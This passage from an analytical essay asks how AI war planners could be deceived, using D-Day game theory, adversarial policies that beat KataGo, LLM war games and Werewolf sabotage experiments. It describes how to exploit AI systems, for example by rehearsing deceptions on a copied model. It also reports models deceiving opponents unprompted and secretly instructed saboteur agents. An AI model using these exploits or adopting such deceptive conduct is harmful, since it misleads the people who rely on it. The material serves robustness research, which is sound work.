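The last row is easy to verify. If the attacker sends everything to the real target, the sensor identifies that target, 75% of the defenders go there, and his advantage is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If he sends just under half there and feints with the rest, only 25% of the defenders are at the real target, and his advantage is still 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

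Perfect sensors still leave the defender better off than near-blindness does, so the model gives no reason to avoid buying them, but it does affect how a planner should use them. Beyond the dividing line, the better the sensor, the more of his force the defender should keep away from the place it indicates. Most people would expect the reverse, and a planner might make the same mistake. If it responds to a perfect sensor by sending all the defender's troops against the larger enemy force, the enemy can feint with 51% of his troops, attack with 49%, and gain an advantage of 0.49, nearly twice what he could get against correct play.

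This gives some support to the view of two US Army officers, Askew and Salinas, that a deceiver can exploit an enemy who sees everything. But the sensor in the model only counts troops. A fusion system that also detected which of two forces was stockpiling ammunition would give the defender information about intentions, which the model leaves out. The attacker also has to know roughly how good the sensor is, because a feint that is too small for it will fail. And the result that less noise hurts the attacker in the noisy range has been proved only for defenders who care about the average outcome. More cautious defenders divide their troops more evenly in that range, which helps the attacker.

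Hendricks and McAfee also had Fortitude in mind, and they class it as the noisy case, in which the attacker makes a small feint and sends most of its force to the real target. Crawford objects that the Allies' fakes took so few resources that they were more like messages that take none than like diverted armies. He is right about Patton's radio traffic. The bombing of the Calais area fits Hendricks and McAfee's model better, because every sortie flown there was one fewer against Normandy.

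### How deeply language models reason about an opponent

Economists describe the depth of such reasoning by levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about his opponent, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses four games in which each level leads to a different move, so a single move reveals the player's level. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points. Each gets what he asks for, plus a bonus of 24 if he asks for exactly two points less than the other. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

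Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents that reasoned at levels up to 9. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models came within one level of the correct answer in 81 to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Three of the models usually gave the exact answer. Sonnet did so in only 41 to 54% of trials because, beyond level 4, it tended to stop one step short, although it calculated each step correctly.

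This is deeper than people usually go. Zhang and Sarkar cite an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason reached about three levels in guessing games, while people reached fewer than two. *CHBench* (2025), another test of this type, described the choices of the models it covered with only four levels.

Estimating an enemy's level of reasoning to within one is not enough if the enemy is a deceiver, though. With two coasts to choose from, the next round of reasoning reverses the answer, so a planner that stops one round short defends the wrong coast.

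An enemy also doesn't announce how deeply he reasons. In a second condition, Zhang and Sarkar gave the models only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which were enough to infer his level of reasoning reliably. The models still found the exact answer in 81 to 91% of trials in the points game. They found it in 55 to 66% of trials in a five-player version, 10 to 18% in an auction, and under 3% in a bargaining game. A planner that infers an enemy's habits well in one kind of situation may therefore almost always fail in another.

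In two notable errors, the models judged the opponent correctly but chose the wrong move. Against a naive opponent, they often went several steps too far. Against the most sophisticated opponent, they usually predicted his move almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they fell back on the naive request of 70. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which examines the internal states of three open-weight models as they play, likewise traces their failures to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. A tester who reads only the planner's assessment of the enemy would not see that the planner fails to act on it correctly.

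The models did better when they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet did this in 6% of trials, and was right in 40% of those and 19% of the others. DeepSeek did it in 66% of trials, and was right in 21% of those and 10% of the others. The models may reason this way more often in easier trials, so telling them to consider the enemy's expectations might not produce the same gain.

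Models might also reproduce the published answer to a famous game without working it out. Zhang and Sarkar cite two other studies from 2026. In one, performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated ones. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs so that it was wrong.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on new games generated by software rather than on familiar ones. These were two-player betting games with hidden cards, in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of the games. The researchers calculated the exact equilibrium for 27 games, and in those the leading models did as well against equilibrium play as a perfect player would, while weaker models lost. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average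 score over the 50 games, and Llama 3.3 70B was far behind all the others.

This is good news for anyone who uses a leading model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe from exploitation, because a planner can hold its own against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium strategy itself. In the D-Day game, a German planner that always defended Calais would lose 0.6 on average to an equilibrium attacker, the same as a defender who played the equilibrium strategy. But an attacker who knew the planner always defended Calais would go to Normandy every time and gain 1.

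Each match in *GENSTRAT* was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, so nobody had time to discover such habits. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models' reasoning about the opponent did not yet help them in this format. When a model played against a fixed program and could read its strategy, the model gained about 0.7 chips per game, a gain as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over the average model. An enemy who knew a planner's strategy would presumably benefit similarly.

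There is less evidence on whether models trust an adversary's messages. Most experiments with messages that don't directly affect payoffs cast the model as the possible liar. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), for example, had 18 models announce a move in simple two-player games and measured how often they then made a different one. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) included a model as the victim, a tourist taking advice from a restaurant consultant whose interests differ from his. But the researchers set the tourist's level of trust, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have trusted the consultant on its own.

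People trust such messages too much. In an experiment that Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and told a receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number, but the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number two higher. In equilibrium the receiver ignores the message and picks 3. The actual receivers let the message influence them and chose higher numbers than they should have. An AI planner that partly believes an enemy's messages may therefore be no worse than the staff it assists.

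### Which type the planner is

To test how a planner treats an enemy's message, the tester can describe the D-Day game to it in ordinary words, with invented names for the coasts. He states the payoffs, says that the enemy wrote the message, and asks which coast to defend. He runs this 200 times with a message naming the more valuable coast and 200 times with a message naming the other. With that many runs, a difference of less than about ten percentage points in how often the planner defends a given coast could be chance.

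The table keeps the names Calais and Normandy and shows the patterns he might see when a = 1.5. The last column gives the average loss against an enemy who knows the planner's habit.

| Planner | Response to "Calais" | Response to "Normandy" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | Defends Calais | Defends Normandy | 1.5 |
| Inverter | Defends Normandy | Defends Calais | 1.5 |
| Fixed | Defends Calais | Defends Calais | 1.0 |
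| Equilibrium player | Defends Calais 60% of the time | Defends Calais 60% of the time | 0.6 |

Believing the message and inverting it are equally dangerous here. Ignoring it is safer, even for a planner that always makes the same choice. A planner that ignores the message and randomises its choices in the right proportions loses at most 0.6 on average against any enemy.

Many planners will turn out to respond the same way each time to the same intelligence, because an owner who wants repeatable results may set the model to return its most probable answer. Any random choice between plans then has to come from outside the model. Commanders may dislike choosing at random which coast to defend. If losses are proportional to the number of missing defenders, they can get the same protection as a 60/40 random choice by sending 60% of the reserves to Calais and 40% to Normandy. But if neither part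 is strong enough to hold its coast, dividing the reserves is worse than sending them all to one coast at random.

The guarantee can also mean giving up a better result against a predictable enemy. With the first set of shares, where most attackers were liars or truth-tellers, a sophisticated defender lost 0.2 on average because he knew that most of them would go to Calais. An equilibrium player would have lost 0.6. A planner with accurate information about its enemy's habits can therefore do better than equilibrium play, but it risks being wrong about them. The case for the guarantee is stronger when the owner knows less about the enemy.

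Changing the payoffs shows whether the planner is working out the answer. If Calais becomes worth 3 instead of 1.5, an equilibrium player should defend Normandy 25% of the time instead of 40%. A planner that keeps its old proportions may be repeating an answer it has read.

The tester can also supply a record of the enemy's past messages and actions. A sophisticated planner should use this record but rely on it less when more is at stake. Crawford cites a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a hostile sender tells the truth until a lie is valuable enough, then uses the trust he has built up to deceive. A planner that trusts a source with a perfect record as much on the eve of an invasion as in a quiet week can be fooled this way, as MI5 fooled the Germans through Garbo.

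To check how the planner uses good sensors, the tester should tell it that the enemy has split its forces 51% to 49%, that the sensor reliably identifies the larger force, and that the enemy knows how good the sensor is. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the correct response is to keep a quarter of the defenders where the smaller force is. A planner that sends every defender to the larger force is acting as a believer, even though the sensor's report is true.

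### Enemies outside the modelled game

These guarantees hold only within the game that the planner has modelled. If it values Calais at 1.5 when the enemy values it at 3, it will leave Calais undefended 40% of the time. An attacker who always lands there gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, whereas correct play would have limited him to 0.75. If the real landing is on a third coast that its model leaves out, randomising between the other two does not protect that coast.

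Self-play programs have come close to equilibrium in games such as poker, where the rules list every possible move, but nobody can write such a list for a war. A deceiver can also distort the planner's understanding of the game, as the Allies did when they inflated the Germans' already excessive estimate of Allied strength. A planner that reasoned perfectly from the same estimate would probably have guarded Calais against a second landing, as the Germans did.

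A tester can check whether the planner trusts its briefing too much by leaving the enemy's real target off the list of possible targets while including a few reports that point to it. A careful planner should question the list or keep a reserve that can reach other places. A planner that divides all its forces between the listed targets has assumed the list is complete.

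## What games and simulated wars show about misleading strong AI players

Several AI programs now beat the best human players at games of bluffing, so they must have some way of coping with deception. But Go programs far stronger than any human have lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. An assessor therefore can't judge from playing strength alone how easily an enemy could mislead a planner, and also needs to know whether anyone has seriously searched for the planner's weaknesses.

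### How self-play programs price in a bluff

Poker gives the simplest example. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one player bets another 100, with either an unbeatable hand or nothing. His opponent can fold, or pay 100 for the chance to win 200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling gains nothing on average:

(1/3 × 200) − (2/3 × 100) = 0

If the player bluffed more often, his opponent would profit by always calling, and if he bluffed less often, his opponent would do better by always folding. The opponent should call half the time, because a bluffer who risks 100 to win the 100 in the pot then breaks even.

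An opponent who plays this way doesn't detect bluffs, and half of them succeed, but he calls often enough that the bluffer loses as much on the failed bluffs as he wins on the others. An attacker would gain nothing on average by trying to deceive a defender who did the same, but any particular landing could still surprise the defender.

Self-play can teach a program these proportions. If the program never bluffs, its copies learn to fold to every large bet. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so the copies start to bluff, which soon makes calling profitable again. Training can repeat this cycle indefinitely. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe how they damped the cycle in Ataraxos, their program for the board game Stratego. They started with a heavy penalty for straying from random play, and gradually reduced both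 the penalty and the size of the program's learning steps. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

### Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io

Poker programs such as Libratus overtook the best professionals in the late 2010s, but a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, where the first player to capture the enemy flag wins, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. The opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights, so a player can advance a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

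Before each move, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess the identities of the hidden pieces. It plays out its candidate moves against many of these guesses, raises the probability of the moves that turn out well, and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks, received $100 for every win, and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely repeat anything that worked. Experienced players said the program's pieces were hard to read, and that it avoided some common bluffs but tried others that people consider far too risky.

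An earlier program shows why the conditions of that match matter. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 online Stratego games in 2022, but its opponents didn't know they were playing a program and had no reason to look for a repeatable trick. At the 2023 world championship, most of the highest-ranked players who played against it won.

Ataraxos learned what to expect from an opponent by playing itself, so its guesses describe what a copy of itself would be hiding. In tests by Sokota and colleagues, tailoring its play too closely to those guesses did far more damage than making the guesses worse. The full program rated 2,218 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Replacing its guesses with ones that suit a random opponent lowered the rating by only 70 points. Letting it choose whatever looked best against the imagined opponent, with nothing to keep it close to its usual style of play, lowered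 the rating by 485 points, leaving it well below the version that didn't search ahead at all.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million. It samples a few hundred of these and computes an approximate equilibrium for the play that could follow. Older programs for such games sometimes assumed that the opponent could see everything, which rules out bluffing, whereas Obscuro also considers what the opponent may wrongly believe.

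Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to four and won 97 of 100 games against other players. It doesn't need very deep reasoning about what each player knows. It discards a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out, although Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine levels of "I think that you think" connect two positions. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, a pace that favours a computer more than the pace of campaign planning would. Obscuro also played better when it chose among at most three moves than when it randomised freely, but that test was against another version of itself, which did not try to exploit a predictable opponent.

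Generals.io is closer to a war, because the players move armies in real time across a map they can only partly see. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so they still won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

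These are good results against opponents who hide and feint. They are much weaker evidence about a deceiver like the Allies in 1944, who invented an army group under Patton, because the rules of these games prohibit that kind of invention. A Stratego player can disguise a piece but can't add a forty-first, and nobody can forge a sighting in Fog of War chess. Sokota and colleagues claim practical value only for problems that a fast and accurate simulator can reproduce, and a simulator that left out dummy units would train a planner to treat every unit it detected as real.

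### How Go programs lost to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid that both can see in full. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for the move it would make in any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move,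 which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games to the attacker, which amateurs beat easily.

The attacker lures KataGo into building a chain of stones that forms a loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network estimates a group's safety with a shortcut, passing counts of free points from stone to stone. This would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. On a loop, the count can presumably go round and include the same points twice, which makes a doomed group look safe.

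*Adversarial policies in Go* describes one such game. The attacker began encircling a group of KataGo's stones on move 74, and KataGo could have saved the group with simple moves at any time until move 189. In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

Askew and Salinas propose misleading AI systems with accurate data, but their proposal includes no experiment. KataGo's defeats come close to one. The program had the correct position of every stone but misjudged a pattern it had almost never encountered.

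The exploit took a great deal of rehearsal to find but very little to use. A Go expert on the team studied the attacking program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several different Go programs in the same way. Without further training, the attacking program did poorly against other Go programs, winning only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and under 4% against ELF OpenGo. The idea behind an exploit may therefore work on a planner that the deceiver has never had access to, even if the exact moves don't.

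### Attempts to repair the flaw

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers were already using the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions with loops. For the second, Tseng's team put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the copy learned to counter it. For the third, they trained a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the old type was the cause. They then trained attackers against all three programs.

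| Repair | Attacker's win rate (65,536 positions per move) |
|---|---|
| Training on looped positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The first two repairs stopped the attacks they were designed for. KataGo's developers made it almost immune to the original attacker with little downside, and after nine rounds the other copy beat every earlier attacker. But new variants of the loop still worked, even though a human player would hardly notice how they differed from the old ones. One attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against a version that searched 512 positions per move.

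The repairs also made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. An army that retrains its planner after every known deception would likewise be well protected against a repeat and partly protected against a variation.

Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely sees a loop, and when it does, its opponent misjudges the loop too, so the opponent doesn't exploit the mistake.

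The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and its training has continued since, so the current version may well be harder to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a game-playing program fails, without first training an attacker. That could make weaknesses easier to find for the program's owner and for an enemy who has a copy.

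It is unclear whether Ataraxos has a flaw like KataGo's. Its opponents were humans and a few older programs, none trained to exploit it. The public had used KataGo for three years before anyone exploited the loop. But Wang and colleagues name the methods behind the poker and Stratego programs as a possible remedy, since these are designed to produce play that nobody can exploit, not just play that beats a copy of the program.

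Much of the danger comes from rehearsal. Suppose that one deception story in fifty would completely fool a given planner. A deceiver who picks a story blind has a 2% chance of success. If he can try 200 stories on an exact copy, the chance that he finds at least one that works is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If an attacker rehearses on a copy that shares only half of the real planner's weaknesses, a deception that worked in rehearsal would succeed about half the time, compared with 2% for guessing. An attacker who has no copy and will fight this opponent only once would have a success rate much closer to 2%. The win rates against KataGo therefore indicate what an attacker could do with a stolen or publicly available model, but they greatly overstate what he could do without one.

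### MaNa's raids on AlphaStar

In January 2019, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time war game StarCraft II, lost a live exhibition game to a tactic resembling a military feint. Its opponent was the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa and had lost all five of his earlier games against it. MaNa repeatedly flew a transport carrying two powerful ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time AlphaStar turned its main army back to meet the raid, the transport left and the army set off again. AlphaStar did not consistently keep a suitable guard at home, and MaNa used the delays to build the force that won the game.

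The raids were real, so the tactic didn't depend on false information. AlphaStar overreacted to a small threat, like a military staff that sends its whole reserve to every beach where a patrol boat appears. However, one game is weak evidence, and the version that lost was a prototype that had trained for only about a week. It also had to move a camera around the map, while the versions that won could view all visible parts of the map at once.

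### Language models in the fog

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, tested language models in a small war game. Two models face each other on a 13-by-7 grid, each with a base to protect. They mine resources, build tanks, aircraft and drones, and see only what is near their own units and buildings. A model can win by driving a tank to the enemy base, or by building a missile silo, collecting 25 units of uranium and launching a nuclear bomb. Uranium stocks are secret, so either side can lie about them. The models can also send free messages, propose peace or a ceasefire, or demand surrender. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches in various pairings.

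The game engine rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions as illegal. Rejection rates ranged from 1.1% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6% for Grok 4.3, which lost all four of its matches, but across the 15 models the link between rejection rate and winning was too weak to rule out chance. Ricci attributes about 58% of the rejected actions, or about 3% of all actions, to models losing track of the hidden board, such as by firing at an enemy that had moved away or giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. The largest group of errors, acting on a square the model couldn't see, may also partly reflect a forgotten rule. No opponent caused these errors by deception, so they give a rough idea of how accurately a model tracks the board before anyone tries to mislead it.

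The models often misled each other without being told to. When a model built a silo, its message that turn mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time and covered peaceful matters such as the economy 36% of the time. When a model built tanks, its message reported this 41% of the time. Some of the omissions about silos may be due to forgetfulness. Ricci also sorted the messages by keywords, which can miss indirect hints.

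Threats and boasts near the end of a match carried almost no information about who would win. They appeared in 47 of 168 messages from the eventual loser and 46 of 168 from the eventual winner, a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 46 ≈ 1.02, so the right response was to ignore them.

The models mostly ignored what the enemy offered or demanded, accepting one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 demands for surrender. A model that expects to win has good reason to refuse a draw whether or not it believes the other side, so these refusals may not show resistance to manipulation.

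The only peace offer to be accepted came with a false claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and offered a draw. According to Ricci's figures, it had 24. GLM, which had 11, found the threat credible and accepted. Believing the lie did GLM no harm, because DeepSeek needed only one more unit to make the threat real. DeepSeek may even have hurt itself by settling for a draw when it could probably have won within a turn or two.

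The experiment did not measure how often an enemy sent its tanks to the wrong place because of a message, which would be the aim of a strategic deception. The models were also unevenly matched and played only 3 to 15 matches each. The rules changed between versions, and the instructions for all 54 matches included two pieces of tactical advice.

Each turn, the models received only the current board, some remembered buildings, the results of their last turn and up to 40 of the most recent diplomatic messages. A model would no longer have its sighting of enemy tanks from five turns earlier, but it could still read the assurance the enemy sent that same turn. A planner with this kind of memory would gradually lose its scouts' reports and be left with the enemy's claims.

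An older test, *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compared how well models and people read a battlefield. It used positions from a Chinese wargaming platform and asked multiple-choice questions about terrain, units and who had the advantage. People scored 79.9 on average and the best model scored 58.2, with the widest gap on questions that required an overall judgement. The models included GLM-4V and an early version of Doubao, so the gap has probably narrowed a great deal. Nobody had falsified the positions, so the test doesn't show how easily models or people can be deceived.

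### A trusted player who changes sides

The party game Werewolf is a better measure of being deceived, because a team loses if it believes the wrong player. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who try to kill someone every night. The other six are villagers, who win if both werewolves are expelled. Each day, everyone talks and then votes to expel one player. One villager, the Seer, learns a player's role each night, and a second, the Doctor, can protect someone from attack.

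In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had language models play all eight parts, then secretly gave one player a different goal. They used four models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 27B, and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. When no player's goal was changed, the villagers won about 71% of the time. They won significantly less often when a player on their own side was trying to make them lose. The effect was largest when that player was the Seer, which cut the win rate by up to 57 percentage points.

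The Seer resembles a double agent such as Garbo. The other players have good reason to trust the Seer, who has information nobody else can check. The werewolves gain far more from controlling the Seer than from controlling an ordinary villager. Even players who were merely selfish did harm. Doctors who cared only about their own survival protected themselves up to six times as often as before.

The other players had little chance of noticing the treachery. A loyal Seer revealed its role or its findings in 53% of its statements and a treacherous one in 45%, so the traitor's rate was 0.85 times the loyal Seer's. The saboteurs' private reasoning differed clearly from that of loyal players. An owner who saves his agents' reasoning can check it for this difference, but he can't read the reasoning of an enemy who writes the reports those agents receive.

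Fauchard and colleagues used small or mid-sized models and did not compare them with human teams, and people also lose badly at Werewolf when they trust the wrong player. Liars are easier to find in the game than in war in one respect, because everyone knows from the start that there are exactly two. But players never learn the roles of those they have expelled, whereas a military staff can eventually compare a source's reports with what happened.

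The same experiment would work on a planning system built from several software agents. The owner secretly instructs one agent at a time to help the enemy, runs the same scenario each time, and compares the plans. If one agent alone can send the reserves to the wrong coast, an enemy needs to control only the reports that reach that agent.

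## Detecting a deception and recovering from it

Counterdeception covers both noticing a deception and limiting the damage it does. Noticing it achieves little on its own. Rommel, for example, correctly expected the landing in Normandy but didn't get the armoured divisions he asked for. A command normally starts by rechecking the reports it already has, because that takes the least effort.

### Rival explanations, including a staged one

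Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst judges several explanations against the same evidence. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) summarises it in five steps. The analyst draws up a table of hypotheses and evidence, judges how likely each hypothesis is, checks how much those judgements depend on a few pieces of evidence, reports the judgements, and lists future observations that would show events taking a different course.

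The method doesn't expose a deception by itself. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tried it on Fortitude South from the German side and concluded that Calais was the much more likely target. It considered deception only at the sixth step, after reaching that conclusion. By then, the analyst had already counted the fake army as evidence for Calais.

The alternative is to give "this is staged" its own column from the start. The percentages in this table are invented. Those in the three middle rows show how likely each observation would be if the explanation at the top of the column were true.

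| | Attack at Calais | Attack in Normandy, Calais threat staged | Attack in Normandy, nothing staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Agents and radio traffic place an army opposite Calais | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Four bombing sorties near Calais for each one near Normandy | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Air defences weak in south-east England, strong further west | 10% | 40% | 40% |
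| Final probability | 42% | 56% | 1% |

To get the last row, the analyst multiplies down each column and divides by the total of the three results:

Calais: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0288

Normandy, staged: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0384

Normandy, not staged: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0008

If the middle column were removed and its 20% added to the last one, the same evidence would put Calais at 95%. The army and the bombing are equally probable whether the threat is real or staged, so only the air defences, which Rommel noticed, can help distinguish the two. A staff that gave staging a starting probability of just 5%, and the last column 35%, would end at 72% for Calais instead of 95%.

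The table puts agents and radio traffic in one row because the same enemy organisation might control both. Dstl also merged several items, including the intercepts and Patton's appointment, into a single entry for the Allied order of battle, but it kept the spies separate as support for that entry. German intelligence also treated the spies as separate support, and so came to see Brutus as confirming Garbo.

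This step takes a few hours of staff time, but it works only if somebody thinks of the right row, and anyone filling in the table today knows from hindsight which row that was.

### The Midway test

Stech and Elsässer argue that Heuer's method can make analysts easier to deceive. Analysts using it judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, and can forget to consider how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. In Stech and Elsässer's version, analysts must estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false, and they must include deception among the hypotheses. Software then links hypotheses, events and evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram that applies Bayes' rule across many connected items, and ranks the possible observations by likelihood ratio. The ranking shows which signs a deceiver would have to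 hide, which he might fake, and which don't help the analyst judge whether a hypothesis is true.

Local deception is an isolated false report, such as one from a broken sensor or a greedy agent, while global deception is a planned operation whose false reports agree over time and across channels. R. V. Jones advised checking how much the data vary as well as their average, since faked data can have a normal average and still be too regular.

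They tested their version on the battle of Midway, from the Japanese side. The Japanese navy expected to surprise the Americans, and the test gave that hypothesis a starting probability of 70%, compared with 9% for an American ambush. After the evidence was included, the probability of an ambush rose to 98%. A version that tracked this probability by date gave 10% in April 1942, 70% in May and 98% on 3 June, the day before the battle.

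To go from 9% to 98%, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 500, yet nine items favoured the ambush and seven counted against it. The ratio is so high because of the probabilities that Stech and Elsässer chose themselves, knowing how the battle had ended. Their list even includes a scout plane's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle. They didn't run the method on a case where no ambush was waiting, so the test can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

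The history suggests that analysis was only part of the problem. In a Japanese war game in early May, players raised the possibility of American carriers appearing on the fleet's flank, but the umpire prevented any effective planning for it. On 2 June the naval staff in Japan estimated that the Americans had discovered the operation and might be sending carriers, but the urgent message did not reach the carrier force.

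Filling in the probabilities took longer than any other part of the procedure. The Midway table has 18 items and three hypotheses, and it required 108 estimates. A language model could draft these in minutes, and researchers already give models techniques of this kind. *Before the Action* (2026) offered 15 models a library of twelve techniques, including Heuer's, and scored the hypotheses the models proposed.

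Ordinary software should still do the multiplication, because Sadhu and colleagues found that models can keep a conclusion even when they know a fact has weakened it. Newer models may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that current reasoning models played twenty questions as well alone as they did inside a framework designed to manage their beliefs. But the answers in that game are honest, and the multiplication takes software no noticeable time.

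### Evidence the enemy would struggle to fake

Once the table shows which observations would distinguish a real threat from a staged one, the command can look for them. It should prefer channels the enemy doesn't control and signs the enemy would need many troops or much time to fake.

The absence of expected signs is also evidence. Suppose aircraft would find large ammunition dumps behind a real army 90% of the time and behind a staged one 20% of the time. If they find none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one to eight against the real army. In the Calais table, that would cut the probability of an attack there from 42% to about 8%. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that such negative evidence improved the analysis. A planner that processes only incoming reports will miss this evidence unless somebody enters where the aircraft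 looked and what they failed to find.

A command can also provoke the enemy into producing evidence. Before Midway, American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". The garrison on Midway radioed, uncoded, that it was short of water, and the Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed that AF was Midway. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have run a test of its own by feinting towards Australia or New Guinea in late May. American radio traffic made it seem that the American carriers were in that region, and their failure to respond might have exposed the deception.

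These checks take aircraft, ships and time, and they can show the enemy what the command suspects. A sign can also be misleading even when the enemy used substantial resources to produce it, as when the Allies' real bombing of the Calais area misled Rundstedt.

### Different models and a separate human team

Running the planner five times on the same reports mostly measures how random its answers are. If its training biases it toward predicting an attack at Calais, all five runs share that bias, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the prediction is right.

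A model from another company is a better check, but it will often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

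The owner therefore has to measure how often two planners make the same mistakes. Suppose each falls for 30 of 100 test stories. If their errors are independent, the second will object to about 21 of the 30 stories that fool the first. If 24 stories fool both, it will object to only six. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, recommends repeating such measurements after every model update. It cites an experiment in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent.

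Taking a vote discards much of what the second model adds. In the Colombian test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers were surely lucky guesses, but one model disagreeing with the rest is still a reason to look at the evidence again.

Using different models does not help if they all read the same planted reports. A separate human team is most useful if it also works from different material, such as the raw reports instead of the planner's summaries, or only the channels that the enemy is least likely to control. The hours the team's officers spend offset part of the time the planner saved.

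### How far people defer to the machine

A human team is a poor check if it simply adopts the planner's answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that the experimenters had secretly made right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers removed the pattern.

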